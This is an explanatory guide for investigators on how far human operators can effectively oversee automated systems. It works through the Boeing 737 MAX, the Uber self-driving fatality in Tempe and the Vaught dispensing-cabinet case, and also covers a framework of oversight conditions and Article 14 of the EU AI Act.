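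In a 2021 civil settlement with families of those killed on Flight 302, Boeing accepted sole liability and said that neither the pilots nor the airline was at fault. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee who died on that flight (CP24 (2026), *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*). His widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court, according to Finn (2026) in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. Payments from a separate $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims were due to begin in September (Ryan (2026), *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

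Boeing's admission of liability settled who would pay, but it cannot resolve the dispute between the investigators. A company may accept full liability for many reasons, including to avoid a trial about its own conduct.

### How to test an assumption about operators

A 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry found that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for checking how pilots respond to failures. An investigator can examine a manufacturer's existing test by asking six questions.

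1. Who took part? Test pilots know the aircraft unusually well. The test should include ordinary crews, among them newly qualified first officers, working in the pairs that airlines would actually schedule.
2. Which alerts did they face? The testers should introduce the underlying fault, such as a broken sensor, and let every resulting alert appear. Boeing reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser.
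3. What warning did they have? The testers should hide the failure within an otherwise ordinary session and record what they told participants beforehand.
4. What had they learned? Participants should have only the manuals and training that customers will receive. A pilot who knows about MCAS from designing or testing it cannot represent one who has never heard of it.
5. What counted as a response? The testers should record when participants recognised the problem, when they acted and whether the action was sufficient. The Ethiopian captain's two seconds of trim would count as a prompt response by some measures, yet it left the aircraft almost as far out of trim as before.
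6. What happened to the slowest crews? An average conceals the people most likely to crash. If a slow or incomplete response leads to disaster, the manufacturer needs to change the design or show that training reliably prevents it. The testers should then repeat the whole exercise after any change to the system. Boeing did run new simulator tests after expanding MCAS in 2016, but again without the alerts that a failed sensor would produce.

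## Examining the oversight role given to the Uber test driver

Training is of limited use when a job requires something people do badly, such as watching a machine that nearly always works. Rafaela Vasquez was doing such a job on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez was alone in the car and was supposed to take over if the software failed. Uber had made that task harder and had removed other protections. Vasquez spent about a third of the drive looking down, while a television show streamed on her phone. An investigator has to establish both what the role demanded and what she did.

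### Why watching a machine is hard

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face one step a second and press a key each time it took a double step, which happened only occasionally. In two-hour sessions, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

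The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied the finding to automated plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, then leave a person to supervise and take over when something goes wrong. That person gets less practice than before, yet has to handle the most difficult situations, often without having followed what led up to them. Bainbridge cited Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

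The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), relies on the related idea of automation complacency, meaning poorer monitoring of an automated system. Researchers have found it in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, among other settings. People are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

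Complacency explains Vasquez's conduct better than the vigilance decrement does. Mackworth's participants missed things even though they were trying to watch, whereas Vasquez's show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Complacency could have developed over earlier shifts, and she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, but it inferred this from general research. Video of her earlier shifts could have shown whether her attention had declined over time, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever examined any.

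### The last six seconds

Uber's software tracked objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the company trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the road.

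The table combines the car's data with the cabin video.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did | What a watchful driver could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down | Herzberg about 350 feet away, but the car is still in a bend |
| 3.9 | Predicts a vehicle travelling in the next lane | Looks down | A clear view from 243 feet as the car leaves the bend |
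| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looks down | Herzberg crossing towards the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later | Collision imminent |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently | Eyes on the road | Herzberg about 12 feet away |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel | |
| 0 | | Brakes 0.7 seconds later | Impact at 39 mph |

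Uber had programmed the one-second suppression to avoid violent braking for false alarms. It applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real. The driver could take over in that time but received no alert. If the maximum permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

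Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because stopping in time already required harder braking than Uber allowed. Braking at once could still have made the car hit Herzberg at a lower speed. Uber relied on the driver to handle the most urgent emergencies, but its first audible warning came too late for anyone to act on.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. An alert 5.6 seconds before impact might therefore have helped, while one at 1.2 seconds probably would not. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, though, because the earlier event was less urgent. However, alerting her to every object the software could not identify would have produced many false alarms.

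### How long an attentive driver had

The NTSB began its estimate where the car left the bend, because drivers in a bend usually look along their own lane. Police established a maximum braking rate of 0.92 g from the car's capabilities and the road surface. At that rate, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. Investigators calculated that a driver who braked within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend could have stopped before reaching Herzberg.

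This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full stopping time from the time to impact, even though a car covers less ground each second as it slows. At 44 mph the car covered about 64.5 feet a second, and braking at 0.92 g slows it by about 29.6 feet per second every second. The stopping distance is therefore 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6), or about 70 feet. A driver 243 feet away could have travelled another 173 feet before braking, which takes 2.7 seconds. Brakes need a moment to reach full force, so the real limit was probably between 1.9 and 2.7 seconds.

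The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Its investigators visited the road at the same hour as the crash and found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. The car's camera made the road look much darker than it was, and Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, so anyone judging from the video alone would have been too lenient towards Vasquez.

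In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet away. This is weaker evidence because the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

Herzberg was crossing at night, outside a crosswalk, and the methamphetamine in her blood may have impaired her judgement. This helps explain why she walked in front of the car. Her crossing was still foreseeable, since both Uber and its drivers expected to meet pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

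### The protections Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no help from the driver, it avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle,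 and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The technical problem was real but solvable. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber also stopped sending a second employee, who had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. It gave the driver a tablet for this task, and having only one person in each car let it run more cars. The tablet made recording easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it. A second person could also have spotted Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to watch the road.

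The remaining safeguard was the cabin camera. Uber told investigators that managers checked the video at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was. But the 18 cases show that managers knew some operators used their phones while supervising the car.

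Uber could also have learned of the wider danger from public sources. In 2017 the NTSB cited a driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in its finding on a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

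### The evidence against Vasquez

Uber's decisions made a lapse more likely and more dangerous, but the records show much more than a brief lapse. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the section of road where the crash later happened. A car at that road's 45 mph limit covers about a third of a mile in that time. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

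The driver told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction. The cabin camera had recorded her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the console. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had played a television show continuously until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash.

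Other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, knew the route and had a clean disciplinary record, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. A police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no grounds to test her for alcohol or drugs. Uber had not made drivers sign its phone policy individually, but had covered it in their first week of training.

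### The prosecution

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony, and declined to charge Uber as a corporation. According to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, called the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

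Vasquez's lawyers gave a different account of the phones from the one she had given investigators. They said she was looking at a work phone on her right knee, which showed a messaging program used by Uber's employees, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records prove that the show was playing, but not which screen she was looking at. Timestamped records from the work phone might have settled this. If the lawyers were right, an investigator would need to ask whether Uber expected drivers to read messages while the car was moving, but Vasquez would still have been looking away from the road.

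Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone, which made a crash a matter of "when". This is a strong argument against Uber, which was responsible for hundreds of operators and could expect some of them to stop watching the road. It is a weaker defence of Vasquez, because expecting some operators to stop watching does not show that any particular one was unable to watch.

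The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber also required her to monitor the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and record unusual events. Brady left out the extra work that Uber had given its drivers when it removed the second employee. But the tablet's data show that this extra work did not distract Vasquez at the time of the crash.

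Some researchers consider Vasquez a moral crumple zone. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that she absorbed responsibility for the failure of a larger system, and that people are generally ineffective as backups to automation. Their discussion of the crash omits her streaming and the finding that an attentive driver could probably have prevented or mitigated it. The term describes her prosecution better than her conduct. She was responsible for not watching, but Uber's decisions also contributed to the crash, and she was the only party criminally charged.

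### A test for any oversight role

The Tempe case shows why an investigator should assess the role separately from the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people need relevant information that they can notice and interpret. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that will work in the circumstances. Accounting for the time limits and long periods of watching in Tempe brings the number of conditions to six.

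| Condition | Question to ask | Vasquez's role |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Could the operator perceive the problem? | Largely met: she could see the road, but the car did not tell her that it was struggling to identify an object |
| Time | Could they notice, decide and act before the harm? | Met for someone watching the road, but not for someone waiting for the alarm |
| Authority | Could they act without permission or penalty? | Met: steering, braking or pressing a button returned control at once |
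| Workload | Could an ordinary person keep this up for the whole shift? | Doubtful: Uber allowed up to 4.5 hours of driving between compulsory breaks, alone and with events to record |
| Practice | Had they rehearsed this intervention, and recently? | Largely met: she had trained for emergencies and had taken control earlier in the trip |
| Real choice | Was there an action that would have changed the outcome? | Met until roughly the last second |

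An investigator should answer these questions from records and trials, as with the tests of pilots' responses. The job description is poor evidence, because a company can write "monitor at all times" whether or not anyone can do it. If a condition was not met, that excuses only the operator's mistakes that it explains. For example, the long hours Uber permitted would be relevant if Vasquez had missed Herzberg while watching the road late in a shift, but the crash happened after about 45 minutes of driving.

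Vasquez could therefore have done the job that night by staying watchful. But Uber needed every driver to stay watchful throughout every shift, and it rarely used its cabin cameras to check whether they did, so its design of the role was still inadequate.

Some failures are impossible for any operator to correct. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual actions from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many cases and change the system. Vasquez could have braked for Herzberg, but only Uber's engineers could have found and fixed the flaw that made the software discard an object's history whenever it reclassified the object. An investigator should therefore apply the six conditions to everyone with an oversight duty, including those outside the car.

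### Does having a choice make people feel responsible?

The sixth condition, a real choice, is the easiest to fake. A company can offer an operator several buttons and record which one they pressed, even if none would have prevented the harm. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility.

The 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. It left the correct action available in the first nine videos, but in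 the tenth every action led to a crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The one-option group also made the most accurate decisions, with no significant difference among the other three groups. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, although they were always free to do so.

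Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. Yet no choice could have prevented the final crash, and participants with two or more options felt more responsible than those with one. An interface might therefore lead operators to accept blame for harm they could not have prevented. The experiment cannot establish this, however, because participants with more options had also made more mistakes in earlier rounds and may have felt responsible for those crashes.

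The participants were novices facing no real consequences, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. The study still gives investigators a reason to be careful with an operator's confession. Someone who says "I chose it, so it was my fault" may be right that the interface offered a choice but not know whether another choice would have helped. Faas and colleagues warn designers against "pseudo-choices", options that seem to give operators control but don't give them a real way to prevent harm.

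### People who approve AI outputs

The six conditions also apply to people who approve what an AI system produces, such as a radiologist who checks scans that software has flagged, or the AWS engineer who let Kiro change a live system. These reviewers usually have more than a few seconds for each output, but the exact time depends largely on how many outputs their employer expects them to check.

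Suppose a reviewer must approve 240 AI-drafted decisions in a six-hour shift, which allows 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 60 of them. The employer has in effect decided that the other 180 will go out without a proper check. If one draft in 240 contains a serious error, the reviewer will see about one such draft per shift, among hundreds of sound ones. Complacency develops under these conditions. When a missed error harms someone, the reviewer will be on record as having approved it.

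Time is only one of the conditions that can fail in this kind of work:

- A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary lacks the information to find what it left out. They need the source documents as well.
- Authority to reject an output means little if the employer penalises delay. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.
- Reviewers who rarely do the underlying task themselves may lose the skill needed to judge it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.
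- A button marked "reject" is a real choice only if rejecting the output leads to a correction or a safe alternative.

Adding a second reviewer can help, but only if each person knows what they are supposed to check. Gaube and colleagues used their framework to document oversight of an AI hiring system and found that responsibility could become blurred between two designated overseers. They tried the framework in four fields and showed that it could expose such problems, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. They also note that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, which may need limits set before deployment.

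An investigator can test an approval role with evidence most organisations already hold. Logs show how many outputs each person handled, how long they spent on each and how often they rejected one. A very low rejection rate may mean the system is accurate or that nobody is really checking, so the employer should also insert known errors and count how many reviewers find them. The investigator should look first at the role if most reviewers miss the same error under normal working conditions, and more closely at the conduct of a reviewer who missed it if nearly all the others caught it.

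### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will soon require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to consider these questions in advance. Under Article 14, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. A developer should foresee that a driver may watch a phone while the car drives itself.

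IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that the people overseeing the system must also be able to stop it or override its decisions, and must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements closely match the conditions on information, authority and real choice. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum caseload, so anyone challenging an impossible workload would have to argue that it prevents people from overseeing the system "effectively". Warning reviewers about automation bias is also a weak remedy on its own, because it does not give them more time or make errors less rare.

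These rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies show compliance were late. According to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Until the rules apply, an investigator cannot treat a failure to meet Article 14 as a breach of the Act, but can still ask the developer what evidence it had that a person could do the job it assigned them.

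## Examining overrides in the case of the nurse and the dispensing cabinet

Uber relied on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Many hospitals do the reverse, using a computerised cabinet to limit which drugs a nurse can take, though the nurse can override the limit. When an override ends in harm, its value as evidence against the operator depends on how unusual the override was, even though it looks like a plain breach of a safety rule.

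In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, overrode a dispensing cabinet and took a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. Her patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught made serious mistakes, but the hospital had also made the wrong drug easy to reach.

### How a dispensing cabinet works

An automated dispensing cabinet is a set of locked, computer-controlled drawers on a hospital ward. Normally a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist checks the order, and the drug then appears in the patient's profile, the list of medicines approved for that person. The nurse searches the profile for the drug by name, and the cabinet opens the right drawer.

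An override skips the pharmacist's review and gives the nurse a much longer list of drugs, any of which the cabinet will release for any patient. *Medication overrides pose much higher level of risk* describes overrides as essential in emergency departments, where a patient could die waiting for the review. But the nurse has to choose the right drug from the longer list without help. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory warned about mistakes with alphabetical lists, citing an intensive care unit that had mixed up diazepam, a sedative, and diltiazem, a heart drug, three times.

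### From the search to the injection

The best source for what happened is the federal inspection report, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). Murphey, who was 75, had entered hospital on 24 December with bleeding in the brain and was improving. Two days later she was due for a scan, and because she was claustrophobic, a doctor prescribed Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The radiology department's nurses declined to give it because she would need monitoring. Her ward sent Vaught to give it. Vaught was helping wherever she was needed that day and was also training a new colleague.

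The doctor's order reached the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. Vaught typed "VE" to search Murphey's profile, but the cabinet searched generic names by default, so Versed did not appear. According to Human Factors 101's *Is human error a crime?* (2022), she confirmed on another computer that the order existed and went back to the cabinet. She then chose the override, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, while leaving the patient conscious. The cabinet logged the withdrawal at 2:59.

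Vaught was talking to her trainee about another patient's test as she searched. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name. She put the vial in a bag, wrote "Versed" on it, went to radiology, injected Murphey and left. A porter later found Murphey unresponsive, and the emergency call went out at 3:29. Staff restarted her heart, but she had suffered severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

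The table separates the conditions that the hospital and its equipment created from the checks that Vaught missed.

| Step | What the system allowed or lacked | What Vaught did or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Brand names did not appear unless the nurse selected a brand-name search | Did not select it or search for midazolam |
| Override | Two letters were enough to find a paralysing drug, with no pharmacist's review | Used an override for a patient who was not in an emergency |
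| Selection | Vecuronium came up first | Took it without reading the name |
| Preparation | The main warning was on the vial's cap | Missed it, and did not treat the powder as a sign of the wrong drug, although Versed is a liquid |
| Scan | Radiology had no barcode scanner | Could not scan the vial there, but could have read it |
| Monitoring | Hospital policy did not say how to monitor patients after giving such drugs | Left immediately after the injection |

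Vaught said she had thought the powder was a substitute for Versed that the hospital had bought during a drug shortage. She said she had asked Murphey's nurse whether the patient needed monitoring and that the nurse had said no. That makes it easier to understand why she left, but even Versed can slow a patient's breathing. Someone who had stayed would probably have noticed that Murphey was in trouble.

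### Counting the warnings

Prosecutors said that Vaught missed at least ten warnings and red flags, according to WBIR's *Prosecutors*. Advisory Board (2022), citing court documents, reports that at least five were on the cabinet. One message said that the drug was not on Murphey's profile, and another, in a red box, said that overrides were for urgent orders. A letter from Vanderbilt, quoted in NewsChannel 5's *TBI report on nurse killing patient*, said that the system also identified vecuronium as a paralysing agent and that Vaught had to go through five screens.

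Human Factors 101 asked whether all these warnings existed in December 2017 or whether the hospital had added some afterwards. The warning on the cap certainly existed, because federal inspectors examined the vial and found the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT" on its red top. To confirm the on-screen warnings, an investigator would need the cabinet's settings from that day, because a later demonstration would prove little if the hospital had since changed the machine.

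Once Vaught believed she was holding Versed, that belief could keep her from heeding several of the ten warnings, so they were not ten independent chances to notice the mistake. Prosecutors said she "ignored" the warnings, which can mean that she read and dismissed them or that she never took them in. Dismissing them would be much stronger evidence of recklessness, but the number of warnings doesn't show which happened.

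### What the hospital disclosed

A colleague noticed the name on the vial while doctors were still treating Murphey. Vaught told them about the mistake straight away and filed an internal report. Vanderbilt said it had told the family about the error as soon as it was confirmed, but the inspectors found no record of that conversation in Murphey's file. The hospital fired Vaught on 3 January 2018 and reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to.

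The medical examiner's office recorded Murphey's death as natural, caused by the bleeding. The University of Florida Self-Insurance Program (2022) oversimplifies in attributing this to Vaught's failure to enter vecuronium in the medical record. Vaught told inspectors that a manager had said the new records system would capture the drug automatically. That evening, one of Murphey's doctors wrote in her notes that a wrong medicine might have contributed to the collapse. The hospital's own policy required doctors to report deaths from medication errors to the medical examiner. An official at the examiner's office recalled the reporting doctor mentioning a possible error, but only as hearsay and without naming the drug.

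The case might have ended there if someone had not complained anonymously in October 2018. Tennessee's health department closed the complaint within weeks without disciplining anyone. Federal inspectors arrived days later and found that the hospital's failings had put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Vanderbilt risked losing its Medicare payments until it submitted a plan of correction, which tightened its rules on monitoring patients during transport and after medication.

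Vanderbilt publicly explained that a staff member had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms", as quoted in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*. This was accurate about Vaught's override, but radiology had no scanner for her to bypass.

Prosecutors charged Vaught in February 2019. The medical examiner changed the cause of death to accidental vecuronium poisoning that August, and in September the health department reversed its decision not to discipline her. The state nursing board revoked her licence in July 2021. Its chair said the board was there only to consider the nurse's mistake.

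### The evidence at the trial

The prosecution argued that the override was reckless and that Vaught had disregarded her training. One of its own witnesses, former Vanderbilt nurse Ethan Gulley, weakened the first claim. He testified that all the hospital's nurses were facing delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. Vaught had likewise told the nursing board, "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." She said that nurses had used at least 20 overrides for Murphey alone in three days. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were common.

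The delays do not explain why Vaught's first search failed. The pharmacist had approved the order ten minutes before Vaught withdrew the vecuronium, and Versed was available under its generic name. But a nurse who was used to approved drugs not showing up could easily mistake an empty search result for another delay. The routine helps explain the override, though not the failure to read the vial.

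The trial also produced evidence against the hospital. Ramona Smith, a state investigator, read out her record of a meeting in January 2019. According to that record, the health department believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". Smith's own investigation had covered only Vaught's error. As in the Uber case, prosecutors charged only the operator.

In March 2022 the jury rejected the charge of reckless homicide but convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She could have gone to prison for years. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that in May the judge instead gave her three years' probation, and that the conviction will be cleared from her record if she completes it. The judge cited Vaught's remorse, her lack of a criminal record and the fact that she would never nurse again.

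### The argument over recklessness

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of drug errors, condemned both the prosecution and the verdict. Its *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) accepts the prosecution's definition of recklessness, which requires a person to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but argues that prosecutors proved only that Vaught had disregarded rules. A nurse who has seen colleagues use overrides every day without harm may knowingly depart from a policy and still see no danger in doing so.

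This argument is persuasive about the override, and it fits the jury's decision to reject the more serious charge. But in Tennessee a person can be guilty of negligent homicide without having seen the risk, if she should have seen it and her failure to do so was a gross departure from ordinary care. ISMP's point about what Vaught perceived therefore undermines the conviction less than its criticism of the trial suggests.

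ISMP's stronger evidence is that other nurses had made the same mistake. Before Murphey's death, it had received reports of staff typing "VE" for Versed and taking vecuronium, and of staff overlooking the warning on the cap. In 2016 it had urged hospitals to store paralysing drugs more safely. The reports show that the error was foreseeable and that hospitals could have acted on it. But we can't tell from them how many nurses caught the mistake by reading the vial, because a nurse who noticed in time would have had little reason to report it.

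ISMP thought a fair employer would have consoled Vaught about the mix-up and coached her about her riskier habits. Matthew Garvey, a nursing consultant who trained and worked with her, disagreed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Nurse convicted in patient's death*, 2026) that he would have fired her, although her prosecution inspired him to study law so he could defend other nurses. The substitution test is whether a similarly qualified nurse would have missed the same signs.

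### Changes to cabinets and hospital practice

Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from its override list in early 2018 but left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on it. When inspectors visited that November, a pharmacist typed "RO" and the drawer opened. The hospital said that it had weighed the risks and that delaying the drug in an emergency could also harm patients. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the drug within reach, but the inspectors criticised the hospital for not adding further protections.

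In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to print the paralysis warning in bold red type on the front of the vial. Some hospitals moved paralyzing drugs into sealed emergency kits or wrapped the vials in red plastic. Many now require barcode checks wherever patients receive medication.

In 2020, according to ISMP, at least one cabinet manufacturer gave hospitals the option of requiring five letters for an override search. The Inquirer reports that by May 2026 the two largest manufacturers, Omnicell and BD, had updated their machines so that two letters were no longer enough. Farmer (2026), in *A nurse found guilty of negligent homicide is now a sought-after speaker*, dates the change to after Vaught's trial, but the first version came two years before the trial. An investigator should check how the hospital has configured its cabinets, since the manufacturer may offer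 a protection that the hospital has not switched on.

Typing three letters would distinguish Versed from vecuronium, but it takes four to distinguish it from verapamil, a heart drug. *Minimize Med Errors With Safe ADC Use*, from Hospital Pharmacist's Letter, describes a later case in which somebody used an override and gave an agitated Covid-19 patient verapamil instead of Versed.

### Laws on prosecuting medical errors

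Kentucky responded to Vaught's conviction by limiting prosecutions. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 159* (2024), health care providers are immune from criminal liability for harm arising from their work, except in cases of gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. Byrd and Virgin (2024) note that both chambers passed the bill unanimously and that patients can still bring civil claims.

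The Kentucky law makes an exception for gross negligence, although news reports have described it as immunity for medical mistakes. A Kentucky prosecutor with the evidence from Vaught's case could argue that failing to read the name on a vial was gross negligence, and a Tennessee jury did convict Vaught of gross neglect. The law gives such a defendant another argument but does not guarantee that she would avoid a trial.

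Becker's Hospital Review's *New law shields nurses, promotes medical error reporting* called Kentucky the first and only state to decriminalise medical errors. Minnesota lawmakers also considered a bill prompted by the Tennessee case. It passed a Senate committee despite objections that it gave providers too much immunity, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Bill to Prohibit Criminal Penalties for Medical Decisions Passes Senate Committee*.

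Vaught tried unsuccessfully to regain her licence in 2023. Her three-year probation was due to end in May 2025. That year she spoke about the case more than 20 times, for $5,000 to $10,000 an event. Vanderbilt declined to tell the Inquirer what it had learned from Murphey's death.

### How to examine any override

An investigator can ask five questions to test whether an override was ordinary. The same questions apply when an engineer skips an automated check on a software change.

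1. How often do people use it? Divide the overrides by all the occasions on which the check applied. Murphey's 20 overrides sound like a lot, but nobody has published the total number of withdrawals for her. No national standard defines an acceptable rate either, as Said, Joosub and colleagues, in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, point out.
2. How many people use it? If one nurse accounts for most of the overrides, look at that nurse's habits. If nearly everybody uses them, look at the equipment and the workload. By Vaught's account, several nurses had used overrides for Murphey.
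3. What reasons do they give? The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that many hospital systems can record each alert, each override and the user's explanation. The cabinet asked Vaught for a reason, but she could not remember what she had entered. Compare the stated reasons with the circumstances, because people in a hurry may pick whichever option is quickest.
4. How often is the warning false? Include warnings that are accurate but irrelevant. A message that a drug is missing from the profile may be correct every time and still tell the nurse nothing useful if the profile is usually late.
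5. What happens to the work if nobody overrides? Try it for a shift, with emergency access still available. Vaught said that nurses could not get even a bag of fluids without an override. If that was true, the hospital depended on people bypassing its own check.

The answers may count against the operator. If colleagues used overrides only in emergencies, or always read the label afterwards, a common override rate would not excuse someone who did neither.

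### When a warning is almost always irrelevant

Suppose the nurses on a ward use 1,000 overrides, and the cabinet shows the same warning each time. In 999 cases the nurse has chosen the right drug, and in one a paralysing drug by mistake. At that rate, a nurse who had seen 500 warnings would have about a 61 per cent chance of never having seen a genuine one, and would have learned from experience to click through.

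Now suppose the cabinet shows the warning only for paralysing drugs, which account for 20 of the 1,000 overrides, including the mistaken one. Nurses would probably read a rare warning more often than a constant one. The reading rates below are assumptions.

| | Warning on every override | Warning on paralysing drugs only |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings shown | 1,000 | 20 |
| Genuine warnings | 1 | 1 |
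| Irrelevant warnings | 99.9 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Time to check them all, at 30 seconds each | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share that nurses read properly | 5 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Chance of catching the mistake | 5 per cent | 80 per cent |

Even the better warning is irrelevant 19 times out of 20, but checking it takes so little effort that a hospital could reasonably expect nurses to do it. However, the warning would not protect a patient about to receive verapamil by mistake.

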